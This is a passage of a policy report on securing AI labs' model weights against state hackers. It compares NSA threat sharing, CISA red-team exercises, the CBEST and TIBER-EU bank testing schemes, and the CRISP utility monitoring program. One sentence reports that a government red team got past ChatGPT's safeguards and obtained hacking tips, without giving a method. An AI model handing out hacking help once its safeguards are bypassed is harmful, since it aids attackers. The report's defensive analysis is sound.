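Threat intelligence could be the most important service at both levels, because the NSA might see an operation while the attacker is still preparing it. The center says it has warned contractors before any detectable compromise. But the agency gave Google no such warning in 2009, and people in industry have complained about the quality of the intelligence the government shares. Mitch and colleagues heard in interviews that it is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on. One industry expert said the government sends too much technical detail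 that companies can find themselves and too few assessments that would help executives decide what to do. For an AI lab, a judgment that a particular foreign intelligence service wants its weights would be more useful than another list of suspicious addresses.

In return, a lab would give the NSA its lookup data, which shows the sites its computers contact. Some of those computers may be running models that browse the web for customers, so their lookups could reveal what customers are asking about. The lab could avoid this by sending only its office traffic through the filter, but then the filter would not stop malicious code on the servers that run its models from contacting addresses the NSA knows to be dangerous.

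### Built for small suppliers

The NSA's 2024 report describes the program as direct help for small businesses that support important military projects. About 80% of contractors are small businesses, according to Bickley, and many have outsourced their computer systems and employ few specialists. A free filter and a list of urgent repairs can improve their security a lot. A leading AI lab has plenty of security staff and needs help with a much rarer problem, keeping a foreign state away from a few extremely valuable files that its own researchers use every day.

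The eligibility rule also suits AI labs poorly. The Pentagon funds the services partly to protect its own information on contractors' networks, so only companies that do business with it can enroll. A shipping company that carries military cargo qualifies, but a lab with no Pentagon work does not, even if its weights are a top target for foreign spies. A lab whose model reaches the military through another company may still qualify as a subcontractor.

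Tying the help to contracts also makes it less dependable. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon had already complicated government use of the company's latest models by April 2026. A lab that lost its military contracts in such a dispute, and with them its access to non-public Pentagon information, would no longer meet the NSA's conditions, but foreign intelligence services would want its model weights as much as before.

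## CISA's eight-month red-team test of a federal agency

A lab without a Pentagon contract could still ask CISA for help, since its free services include red-team tests. CISA has published a detailed account of an eight-month test it ran in 2023 on a large federal agency, which it did not name.

### Five months unnoticed

Federal law lets CISA look for weaknesses in civilian agencies' systems without their consent and with or without telling them first, according to its July 2024 advisory on the exercise. For five months, the testers secretly imitated a state hacking group. A few insiders, called trusted agents, knew about the test and could receive urgent warnings, but the people defending the network did not know about it. For the next three months, the testers worked openly with the agency's staff.

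The team got in through a web server that lacked an available security update. It took over the part of the network behind that server but could not reach the main office network from there, so it entered that separately by fooling an employee with a fraudulent email. Inside, it found an old file of passwords for powerful accounts. Two of the passwords had not changed in more than eight years. The team took over the system that controls the network's user accounts, then used the agency's links with other federal organizations to enter one of their networks.

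The agency's staff noticed parts of the intrusion. Security software caught several of the team's programs, but nobody routinely read all the alerts. System administrators investigated strange behavior for weeks without telling the agency's security center. The testers could watch them investigate, and moved elsewhere. A faulty program once sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it. After reaching its main goals, the team used a wider and often cruder set of tools to attract attention. When the team announced itself, the security center did not appear to be investigating.

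CISA also found that the defenders were used to catching the agency's in-house red team, whose methods they recognized. A team with different methods got past nearly all their detection rules. AI labs could have the same problem if their defenders always face the same testers. Google and Microsoft run in-house red teams, while Anthropic and OpenAI appear to hire outside testers occasionally, according to Mitch and colleagues.

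### What the agency changed

During the three open months, the testers met the agency's technical staff every week. They did not reveal which files and addresses they had used, so the defenders had to learn to recognize an intruder by behavior. The staff began reading alerts every day. The agency removed more than 30% of its service accounts, which are used by programs rather than people, and began checking its servers for unusual outgoing traffic. It also rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch because they had too many faults to repair.

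CISA reports measurable improvements in response times but gives no figures. CISA and the agency both had reasons to present the exercise as a success. A second covert test a year later would have been better evidence of whether the improvements lasted.

### Tests that the target requested

CISA needs an invitation to test a private company. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a roughly three-month test that an infrastructure operator had requested. The team sent fraudulent emails to 13 employees. One employee opened the malicious files, but a security control blocked them. The team then found a back door on a web server, probably left by an outsider the operator had invited to look for flaws. The operator's security staff had already warned management about the server's outdated software, and management had accepted the risk.

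The testers considered this opening so dangerous that they reported it officially, even though the warning could expose them. The infrastructure operator's defenders began to hunt for intruders and within several weeks had reduced the team's presence on their Linux servers to four machines. The operator's trusted agents and the testers eventually told the defenders to watch without blocking so that the test could continue. The team still reached some of the operator's most sensitive systems. The federal agency's trusted agents had received a similar warning about their own web server, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update and did not investigate thoroughly.

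Near the end of the test, the team staged 13 events meant to provoke a response. In one, it tried to send a gigabyte of fake confidential data out of the network. The first attempt failed, probably because a filter blocked it, but the team then got the data out in 100-megabyte pieces. Hours later, the defenders blocked the address that controlled the team's programs.

In August 2026 CISA published the results of two more voluntary tests, one at a water utility and one at an organization in the government sector. It had run them at the same time with nearly identical methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) reports that the utility's defenders isolated three infected computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes. At the other organization, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones, and nobody responded to the intrusion.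 The testers had the utility restore their access so they could continue the test and learn what a stealthier attacker could have done.

The team eventually took full control of both networks, but WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) called the utility's result encouraging. It credited staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than a bigger budget.

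CISA's testers got into all four organizations, which differed mainly in how quickly their defenders noticed. For an AI lab, fast detection matters most if the lab also limits how fast data can leave its storage. If that limit means stealing the weights takes 23 days, as in the earlier example, defenders as fast as the water utility's would have plenty of time to stop the theft. The federal agency's defenders missed the intrusion for five months, long enough for a thief to copy the weights six times at that rate.

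### What government testers add

Mitch and colleagues argue that government red teams could complement the tests that labs already run or buy, citing the length of the government's campaigns. Commercial tests typically last two to three months, and a longer test can find weaknesses that a short one misses. But a lab can pay a commercial team to test for longer, and CISA's test of the infrastructure operator was no longer than a typical commercial one.

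Saving money is also a weak reason for the leading labs to seek government testing. The government tests defense contractors and infrastructure operators for free. Free testing could help a small developer, but a company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford to hire testers.

Certification gives a lab some assurance about the testers. The NSA certifies the military's red teams, and US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, accredits them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) sets the rules for these teams, including checks on members' skills, according to ExecutiveGov. The rules also cover which targets come first, how teams report findings and how everyone involved tells a test from a real attack. They fill gaps that the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2020, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles,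 governance* (2024). Certified testers should therefore be less likely to damage a network or exceed their instructions, but certification does not show that they find more weaknesses than good commercial testers do.

The argument from classified knowledge is stronger, because a lab cannot buy that knowledge. A Pentagon program works with several intelligence agencies to build secret reporting on foreign hackers into its tests. The testers can then copy what a particular country's hackers do, and the defenders see that activity without learning how the government knew about it. Some government teams also have experience with isolated networks for classified data, which resemble the storage that SL4 and SL5 require for weights.

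However, CISA's published tests provide little evidence for this argument. CISA says the first phase at the federal agency succeeded with publicly known techniques. An unpatched server and old passwords were enough, and a competent commercial team might have found both. Secret knowledge should matter more at a lab that has fixed such basic faults, but no published test shows how much more.

### How a test at an AI lab could work

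A lab and the government would first have to agree in writing on what the testers may attack. At the federal agency, the testers followed a connection into other federal networks, where CISA also had legal authority. A similar connection at a lab might lead to a cloud provider or a customer, and the testers would have to stop there unless that company had also agreed.

The lab would also choose a few trusted agents, probably including a senior executive and someone who could halt the test at any hour. These agents would need a quick way to ask the testers whether suspicious activity came from the test, because a real intruder may be active at the same time. CISA noted that an unknown party had also exploited the flaw its team used to enter the federal agency's web server.

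The testers could start outside the network, as a foreign hacker would, or inside it with an ordinary researcher's account. Starting inside saves months and shows what a spy on the staff could do, which is especially useful at a lab, where many employees need to work with the weights every day. CISA's reports describe attacks over the network, so a test against the full range of state methods would also need attempts to enter buildings and deceive staff in person.

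The two sides would then have to define success, since the existing standards don't specify in detail how to test whether someone can steal weights. The testers should never copy the real weights, because each copy would also need protection. The lab could instead create a stand-in file of random numbers in the same format as the weights and store it under the same protections. CISA's fake confidential data is a precedent, but the stand-in would have to be much larger. At one megabyte per second, a gigabyte leaves the network in 17 minutes, so a small file would hardly test a transfer limit designed to make theft take weeks.

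The table lists four possible goals for the testers, from the least to the most serious kind of theft, with sabotage last.

| The testers' goal | What success would reveal | How to keep it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Take over an account that can read the weights | Weak sign-in checks or careless handling of passwords | Stop there and send the trusted agents a screenshot |
| Open the stand-in file | Too little protection inside the storage system | Give the file its own label so that nobody opens real weights by mistake |
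| Copy the whole stand-in out of the lab | Failure of the limits on outgoing data and of the staff who watch them | Send it to a server that the lab controls |
| Change a file used in training | A way to sabotage a future model | Use a harmless change in a training run that the lab will discard |

Anyone who can copy the stand-in could probably copy the real weights too, so the lab should cancel the testers' access as soon as they reach a goal and fix any serious flaw at once, even if that reveals the test. CISA made the same choice when it reported the infrastructure operator's back door. A lab has even more reason to do so because it cannot recover stolen weights.

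The full report would be a guide to stealing the weights, so few people should see it. The lab's security chief and top executives need the details, while its board may need only a summary. The government's copy needs protection too. In the infrastructure test, CISA's team kept all the exercise data on servers rented from cloud companies. Mitch and colleagues suggest sharing anonymous findings with other AI companies if the lab agrees, as the NSA and CISA did in 2023 with common faults at large organizations. But with so few leading labs, readers could often guess which one a report described. It would be safer to combine findings from several labs before sharing them.

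### Why labs might refuse

Labs may object that testers would see their trade secrets. The stand-in file protects the weights but not the training methods, which testers might read in code and messages on their way to the storage system. The lab could put some of these systems off limits, but each exclusion would make the test less realistic because a real spy would ignore it. Testers with clearances are used to keeping secrets, and the lab could have an employee watch what they open, but testers could still remember useful ideas they saw.

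Customers' data is easier to exclude. Testers can show that they have reached a store of conversations without opening any of them, and the lab can fill a test account with invented conversations. The agreement would have to state these limits, because testers read private messages if they are allowed to. In the 2026 test, they read the security staff's email at the government-sector organization to see how the defenders were responding.

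A test could also interrupt a lab's work. CISA's accounts suggest that the defenders' response can be a bigger risk than the attack. When the infrastructure operator's defenders noticed intruders on a critical server, the obvious response was to shut it down, but that would have stopped hundreds of systems. The trusted agents prevented the shutdown by telling the defenders the activity was part of the test. A lab in the middle of an expensive training run would need an equally quick way to reassure its staff.

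The fear that the government will use the findings against the lab is harder to answer. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that labs may worry that revealing weaknesses will bring more official scrutiny. They recommend that the two sides first agree on the goals, the limits and the handling of results. Such an agreement can bind the testers, but the lab may still doubt that it will restrain officials elsewhere in the government. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), national security agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. CISA isn't neutral either, since it is helping to build a classified system for deciding which AI models deserve government scrutiny, according to Bhakta's *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (2026).

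Labs could reduce this risk by using private testers who work from government intelligence, as British and European banks do. The government would supply its knowledge of foreign hackers without sending its own staff into the labs' networks.

Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a purple team, in which the government's testers work openly with the lab's defenders. The defenders watch each technique, check whether their tools detect it and adjust them immediately. This gives the lab more control over what the testers see and gives both sides a chance to build trust. The federal agency's experience partly supports this approach, because many of the improvements CISA reported came from the three months in which its testers worked openly with the agency's defenders.

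But a purple team cannot show whether defenders would notice an attack they hadn't been told about. The federal agency might have looked much better in an open exercise, with its staff reading every alert. A lab could sensibly start with an open exercise on a copy of its systems, repeat it on the real systems, and then run a covert test.

### Who would do the testing

Government red teams were short-staffed even before the 2025 cuts. Mitch and colleagues report chronic trouble hiring and keeping staff, and high demand within the Pentagon, and they doubt that the teams could take on AI labs without much more money. If each test lasted eight months, like the one at the federal agency, testing six labs a year would keep four teams busy full time. A proposed national program to reach SL5 would have the NSA run quarterly exercises, which would require still more testers.

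CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Christopher Chenoweth, a senior tester on contract there, wrote that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had eliminated his entire red team and its support staff, more than 100 people. The department then cut a second team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Administration Shakes Up CISA with Staff and Funding Cuts*.

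CISA called reports of layoffs inaccurate. It said it had ended contracts to save money and avoid duplication, that no CISA employee had lost a job as a result, and that its red teams were working without interruption. Both accounts can be true, because the people Chenoweth described were contractors. But CISA's answer does not show that it could still run as many tests as before. Bhakta also reports that the job cuts at CISA since early 2025 included probationary employees, some of them on its red teams.

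CISA as a whole lost about a third of its staff, roughly 1,000 people. By February 2026, organizations that used to turn to it were looking to consultants and industry groups instead, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. In the summer, five Democratic lawmakers asked Congress's audit office to study the cuts and wrote that little was known about how they had affected CISA's services, according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’*.

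CISA is hiring again. In late 2026 the White House said the agency had added more than 200 people and expected more than 400 more in the coming months (IBTimes UK, *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*). About 250 candidates were still waiting for security clearances in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Yet the administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut about 900 jobs. CISA also plans to spend a year reviewing its services and to focus more on threats to critical infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

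None of these figures covers the red team separately. The tests published in August 2026 show that the team still exists and can run two exercises at once, but an AI lab would have to compete for its time with federal agencies, water utilities and power companies. Hiring would not add capacity quickly, since few new recruits are likely to have the experience needed to imitate a state hacking group.

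No government red team is publicly known to have tested an AI lab's own network. Mitch and colleagues named no such test in 2025, and the government's publicly announced work with labs has mostly concerned their models. The June 2026 memorandum could change this. According to Crowell & Moring, it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to set up partnerships that include joint red-team exercises with willing companies. A lab and its testers might well keep the first exercise secret, as Google and the NSA tried to do with their arrangement in 2010.

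## Intelligence-led attack tests on British and European banks

Britain's financial regulators have arranged attack tests on important banks since 2014 through a scheme called CBEST. Private companies accredited by the Bank of England carry out the attacks. The regulators agree the targets with each bank and check that it fixes the weaknesses found. A similar scheme could suit an AI lab that wants a realistic test without government staff in its network.

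### How a CBEST test works

According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators choose which banks, insurers and other financial firms to test as part of their regular supervision. They can also request a test after a security incident, and a firm can ask for one. Once the regulator writes to a firm, the firm has 40 working days to get in touch and start the process.

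The regulator first picks the services whose failure could harm customers or the financial system. The bank lists the computer systems behind each service and agrees with the regulator on what the testers will try to do to those systems, such as read confidential data or interrupt the service. The bank appoints a control group of senior staff, usually with only one expert for each system, and nobody else at the bank should know about the test. The group refers to the bank by a code name, needs the regulator's approval to add a member, and can halt the test at any time.

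The bank then hires one company to study its likely attackers and another to attack it. Both need accreditation from the Bank of England and membership of CREST, an industry body that examines their senior staff and handles complaints.

The intelligence company works for about ten weeks, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, last revised in 2024. It searches from outside the bank, as an attacker would, for exposed servers, leaked documents and useful details about employees. It also works out which hackers might target the bank and how they operate. Real attackers may spend months on this, so the bank speeds up the research by describing its systems and recent incidents. The company then writes fictional scenarios modeled on real attacks, and it must consider a malicious employee and a compromised supplier. The testers turn the scenarios into a plan, which everyone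 involved reviews at a three-hour workshop.

The testing phase lasts about 14 weeks. The testers attack the bank's live systems, unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and usually report to the control group and the regulator every week. If they get stuck, the bank can give them a "leg up", such as access to the internal network, so they have time to test the later stages of an attack. The testers record this help in their report, because a team that needed it has not shown that an outsider could get as far without it.

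The test takes nine to 12 months from start to finish. The testers assess how well the bank's defenders noticed and responded to the attack, but the bank does not pass or fail. The bank then writes a repair plan for the regulator to review, and the regulator follows the repairs, typically for six to 12 months or longer.

### How much government intelligence the tests use

Private companies now supply most of the intelligence for CBEST's "intelligence-led" tests, though the government used to contribute more. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016) describes a review by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for firms that needed one. GCHQ spent about three weeks checking the draft reports on the firm and its likely attackers, then presented its own findings at the workshop.

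The 2024 guide no longer lists GCHQ among the participants. The regulator reviews the reports and checks whether the bank has signed up for a free warning service from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The service alerts organizations to threats against their networks, partly using information from sources that are not available elsewhere. The NCSC also contributes advice to the regulators' yearly summary of findings.

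This change probably makes tests easier to schedule, since the 2016 guide listed GCHQ's availability as a possible cause of delay. Banks may lose little from it, because security companies know a lot about the criminals who attack them. An AI lab would lose more because it has to defend against foreign intelligence services, so the 2016 version of CBEST is the better model for labs.

### What the tests find

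In 13 tests, simulated attackers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test, according to the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025). They most often imitated capable state hackers, organized criminals and malicious insiders. They mostly exploited ordinary weaknesses: unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets or open folders, and accounts with too much access. Some help desks did little or nothing to verify callers, so an impostor could use them to get further into the network. Poorly tuned alarms missed the early stages of some attacks.

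American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* pointed out that banks could have found many of the unpatched flaws in public databases they already use to plan their updates. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) had also stressed basic security and poor access control. CISA's testers found similar faults at the federal agency, which suggests that accredited private testers are as good as a government team at finding them.

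It is harder to tell whether CBEST makes banks safer. The same weaknesses recur from year to year, but perhaps at different firms. The 2025 summary doesn't give the number of firms with each weakness or compare break-ins at tested and untested firms. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called the tests "limited point in time assessments" and recommended automated checks alongside them. This criticism applies even more to AI labs, which may build or rearrange whole computing clusters between tests.

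### How the European Union made the tests compulsory

The Netherlands introduced a similar scheme in 2017, according to the Spanish central bank's *Guia de Implementacion TIBER-ES*. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) and the EU's national central banks published a shared version, TIBER-EU. According to the ECB's *What is TIBER-EU?*, twenty countries have adopted it. Authorities had overseen more than 100 tests by April 2023 (ECB, *More than 100 TIBER tests conducted*, 2023). The common method lets authorities accept one another's tests, so a bank that operates in several countries does not have to repeat the test in each one.

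Each country could decide whether to adopt TIBER-EU. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, authorities select financial firms that must run an intelligence-led attack test at least every three years (European Union's *Article 26 Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes* (2022)). The ECB is responsible for the tests at the most significant banks (Regulation Tomorrow's *Cybersecurity ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*).

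The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) covers the most important banks, payment companies that have handled more than €150 billion a year for two years, the largest trading venues, and big insurers. Authorities can exempt a firm if they judge that its risks don't justify a test.

The active attack must last at least 12 weeks and use at least three scenarios. All but one must reflect known threats, while the other can be speculative. An outside company must always write the threat profile. Some firms may use their own employees as attackers, but they must hire outsiders for at least every third test. An outside team needs a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. The authority can block a company that does not meet these standards or national security rules.

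Within ten weeks of the attack's end, the testers and defenders replay it together and then hold a purple-team exercise. Firms therefore get both a covert test and an open one, as the federal agency did in CISA's eight-month exercise. Each firm must also write a repair plan that identifies the root cause of each weakness and names who will fix it.

### Government rules and private attackers

The main advantage of this arrangement is that it needs few government specialists. The EU requires the authority to assign a test manager and at least one alternate to each test. These officials must know enough to question the testers' plans, but they don't carry out the attacks themselves. CISA, by contrast, has to supply the attackers for every test it runs, and it already struggles to find enough of them.

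The arrangement also keeps officials out of the bank's network. Under CBEST, the bank removes personal information and technical details, such as server names and network addresses, from the reports it sends the regulator. The regulator learns what kinds of weaknesses the bank has but gets much less of the information an intruder would need to exploit them. AI labs could ask for the same terms.

Labs might still worry about how the government would use the results. British regulators openly use a CBEST test to judge a bank's security. The EU rules partly separate testing from supervision by strongly encouraging authorities not to let test managers supervise the same bank during the test. A lab could ask for a stricter rule that also kept the findings from officials who buy or restrict its models.

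The bank chooses and pays the private testers, so they have a reason to please it. CBEST requires them to tell the regulator if they suspect the bank of leaving weak systems out of the test, warning its defenders or pressing for a more positive report. The bank also cannot edit the testers' assessment of its defenders before the regulator sees it. The Bank of England encourages firms to change testers between tests and has said it will look closely at those that don't. These rules make a dishonest test harder to arrange, but the testers still depend on banks for their income.

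The testing company also learns the bank's weaknesses in detail. EU rules require testers to delete the passwords and keys they obtained and to remove any back doors they installed. An AI lab would need stricter safeguards, because a foreign intelligence service might find it easier to break into a small testing company, or recruit one of its employees, than to attack the lab directly.

### Adapting the tests to AI labs

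A lab would first have to find someone to take the regulator's role. Bank supervisors can order changes, but no authority has comparable powers over an AI lab's security. A lab could invite a government agency to approve the targets and follow the repairs. TIBER-EU is meant to be usable in any critical sector, so the method wouldn't need a banking regulator. But the agency couldn't insist on a repair that the lab considered too expensive, and the labs with the weakest security could decline to take part.

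The table shows one way to divide the work.

| Task | Who does it at a British bank | Who could do it at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the targets | The financial regulator | A government agency that the lab invites |
| Describe likely attackers | An accredited intelligence company | A similar company with cleared staff, with the draft checked by an intelligence agency |
| Attack the network | Accredited private testers | Vetted testers who also understand AI computing clusters |
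| Follow the repairs | The financial regulator | The lab's board, plus the agency if the lab agrees |

AI labs may have trouble finding qualified testers. The EU requires testers to know their client's business, and many have worked for banks. Far fewer have worked on the clusters that train and run the largest models. Testers without that experience might look for unpatched servers and stolen passwords but miss a route that researchers use to move weights between clusters. The lab could explain its systems to them, as banks do, but it would have to keep its defenders from finding out about the test. The few leading labs may also provide too little work to support several specialist companies, which would make it hard to change testers regularly.

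A threat profile would also be harder to write for an AI lab than for a bank. Banks have suffered many attacks, so an intelligence company can base its scenarios on real cases, but few break-ins at AI labs are public. The EU's limit of one speculative scenario would be too strict for labs unless an intelligence agency contributed what it knew. The agency could write a tearline report, which would describe how a foreign service operates but leave out the sources, so that testers without clearances could use it.

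A lab would also need broader tests than CBEST provides, because a state might send people into its buildings. The Bank of England says some scenarios, including physical attacks, may fall outside a CBEST test and suggests that firms explore them separately.

### What Britain offers AI labs

Britain has not publicly extended CBEST to AI labs. Most of what it offers them is advice, research and model testing. In November 2023 the NCSC, with CISA and other partners, published guidelines for developing AI securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology based a voluntary code of practice on the guidelines, according to its *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament said the code would form the basis of a global standard. The code and the standard set only baseline requirements, and a lab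 would have to go well beyond them to keep out foreign intelligence services.

The National Protective Security Authority, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, advises British organizations on guarding buildings and managing the risk from their own staff. Labs could use this advice against threats that network tests don't cover.

The AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked more closely with labs, but mostly to test their models rather than the labs' own security. In 2026 its red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The team shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the institute access to private tools and details of their safeguards.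 Their cooperation shows that labs will trust a government body with some of their secrets if the work is voluntary and helps them improve their products.

Britain is studying how to protect the weights themselves. The department, the institute and the NCSC have set up a joint research program on secure computing for advanced AI, according to the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure*. One aim is to protect weights without making models slower or less available. In January 2026 the UK government asked AI companies, security companies and academics what is practical and which ideas are promising enough to research and test in pilots. Intelligence agencies also take part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership with universities and industry that began in November 2024 (Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security*). This research could eventually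 help labs store and use weights more securely, and outside testers could use a pilot to learn how such systems work before they attack a real one.

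## Shared threat monitoring among American electric utilities

American electric utilities can look for real intruders all year through the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP), whereas an attack test measures a bank's defenses over only a few months. Utilities put sensors on their networks, a national laboratory compares the data with classified intelligence, and the utilities receive unclassified warnings. AI labs could use a similar exchange to find out whether an attack on one of them is part of a campaign against all of them.

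### How the program works

The Energy Department runs CRISP with the E-ISAC, the electricity sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). Companies in a sector use an ISAC to exchange warnings about threats. The E-ISAC dates from 1999 and belongs to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which also enforces security standards for the power grid. The E-ISAC has offered CRISP since about 2014, according to NERC.

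A utility that joins the program installs a sensor just outside its corporate firewall, according to Municipal Information Network (2025). The sensor sends encrypted data to the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which runs the program's analysis center. A connection to an unfamiliar server may look harmless to one utility, but if five utilities contact the same server in a week, the analysts have a reason to investigate. They may also recognize the server from classified reports. They can then warn utilities through the E-ISAC, naming the server without revealing how the government knew about it.

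Participants keep ownership of their data and can ask the analysts for help interpreting a threat, according to the E-ISAC's *Information Sharing Guide* (2026). The program has also opened to oil and natural gas companies. Utilities that don't join can still use the E-ISAC's other services, which include a 24-hour staffed telephone line and an automatic feed of malicious addresses into members' security software. Members can post reports anonymously, and the center removes identifying details before sharing a report more widely, unless the member agrees to be named.

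The sensors record only traffic that crosses the network's border, so they won't show an intruder moving between computers inside the network or an employee copying files to a disk.

### Costs, results and trust

Utilities pay a fee to take part in CRISP, but the E-ISAC's guide does not give the amount or the share of the sector that has joined. In Energy Central's *NERC's role in public-private security collaboration can deter utilities from sharing information*, a critic who wanted utilities to use a different ISAC put the cost of the whole E-ISAC at $38 million, which electricity customers ultimately pay.

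The public evidence that CRISP works is thin. The guide quotes satisfied members, some from a 2023 customer survey, but they praise the E-ISAC in general. No published audit appears to have measured how many intrusions the sensors caught or missed, or whether participants suffer fewer break-ins than other utilities. The design makes sense, but a lab that wanted to copy it would have to take its results largely on trust.

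Utilities also have reason to hesitate to share threat information, because NERC can penalize them for breaking its security standards. Ball (2025) told Congress that the E-ISAC keeps voluntary sharing separate from NERC's enforcement to maintain trust. A report by CSC 2.0, a cybersecurity policy group, still concluded that NERC's role can deter utilities from sharing, but another commentator called such worries overblown.

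NERC's standards require every utility they cover to have basic protections such as access controls and malware prevention, so the E-ISAC's warnings go to companies that should be able to act on them. There are no comparable mandatory standards for AI labs.

### Sensors at an AI lab

A lab could put a similar sensor where its network meets the internet. The analysts might then notice data flowing to a server that a foreign intelligence service uses, even if the lab's staff did not know of it. Like the NSA's web filter, the sensor would not protect the isolated storage that SL5 requires, but it could help protect the training methods on researchers' ordinary computers.

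CRISP's analysts can compare traffic from many utilities. Analysts in a similar program for AI labs would see fewer patterns because there are only a handful of leading labs. Most utilities serve their own territory, so they lose nothing by warning a neighbor, but a lab that admits to a breach may lose customers to the labs it has warned.

Much of a lab's traffic also belongs to its customers. The lab could limit the sensor to recording which computers connected, when, and how much data they exchanged, not the contents of conversations. If the lab rents its computing clusters from a cloud company, that company would also have to agree to the sensor.

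### A warning's journey to a lab and back

Government intelligence can also reach a lab that has no sensors. Mitch and colleagues sketch a route in which an intelligence agency shares information through one federal agency that deals with all the labs.

Suppose an American intelligence agency intercepts messages in which two officers of a foreign spy service plan to invite AI researchers to speak at a fake conference and to hide malicious code in the attached schedule. The agency's report is top secret because a reader could work out whose messages the agency is intercepting. So the agency writes a tearline, a version of the report that leaves out its sources. The tearline warns that a state-backed group is sending AI researchers false conference invitations, and gives two web addresses and the name of the attached file.

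The lead federal agency sends the tearline to the security teams of five labs that afternoon, and each team searches its records. Three teams find nothing. At the fourth lab, a researcher received the invitation but ignored it. At the fifth, a researcher opened the attachment nine days ago, and her laptop has since contacted one of the two addresses. The team disconnects the laptop and starts checking what the intruders could have reached from it.

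All five labs report back, including the three that found nothing. The lead agency removes the labs' names and sends the combined findings to the intelligence agency, which learns that the campaign began earlier than it had thought. The intelligence agency then sends more detail, such as the other tools this group tends to install, through the lead agency to the two labs that found traces. The three negative reports are also useful because they suggest that the group has chosen its targets carefully.

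A lab that receives only the tearline can't judge how reliable the warning is, because it doesn't know the source. Employees with security clearances could read the full report but could tell few colleagues about it.

The exchange also depends on an agency having already collected the right intelligence. Mitch and colleagues therefore suggest that the government review how it ranks threats to AI labs in the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, which guides what US agencies collect. They also want a single lead agency because the people they interviewed found the number of government contacts confusing. Some have suggested CAISI for the role, but Mitch and colleagues think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to work that relies on intelligence.

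### Three kinds of intelligence

Mitch and colleagues divide threat intelligence into strategic, operational and tactical. The table applies their categories to the invented campaign.

| Kind | What it covers | Who can use it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Long-term threats and trends | Executives, managers and analysts | The foreign service has made AI training methods a priority |
| Operational | One campaign and its methods | Managers and analysts | The group approaches researchers through false conference invitations |
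| Tactical | Details for immediate use | Security teams | The two web addresses and the name of the file |

The industry expert who complained to Mitch and colleagues about too much technical detail was describing tactical intelligence. This kind of intelligence can stop an attack already under way, but it goes out of date quickly because an attacker can easily switch to a new web address. A strategic assessment stays useful longer and could persuade a lab's executives to pay for isolated storage or accept slower research.

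Survey evidence suggests that few companies rely mainly on official channels for threat intelligence. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 study by the research firm Ponemon Institute of IT staff in North America and Britain whose organizations used threat intelligence. Only 17% named ISACs and similar groups as their main source, and 15% to 18% named a government program. The study is old and did not focus on AI labs, and a company that gets most of its information from a vendor may still value a government warning the vendor could not have given. But the figures are a reason to doubt that labs would use a new channel just because it existed.

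More information can do harm if a security team doesn't have time to read it all and misses an important warning as a result. Mitch and colleagues recommend that labs first tell the government what they need, and that both sides check whether an existing channel could supply it. Anthropic has already asked for classified and unclassified channels to the intelligence agencies.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

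Companies that exchange warnings in the United States rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects them from liability when they monitor their own systems for security and when they share signs of an attack, or ways to stop it, with one another or the government. Without the law, some defensive monitoring might break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

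The law also exempts shared information from public records requests like the one EPIC filed about Google and the NSA. A company that shares a trade secret keeps its legal protection, and federal agencies may use what they receive only for cybersecurity, according to Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The limit on agency use should reassure labs that fear officials will use a reported weakness against them in a contract dispute, although a lab might find it hard to prove that an official had violated it.

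Congress wrote the law to last ten years and has since renewed it only for short periods. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November until January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days. On February 3 President Trump signed a renewal to September 30, which applied retroactively to the earlier gap, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A stopgap funding law extended it into December.

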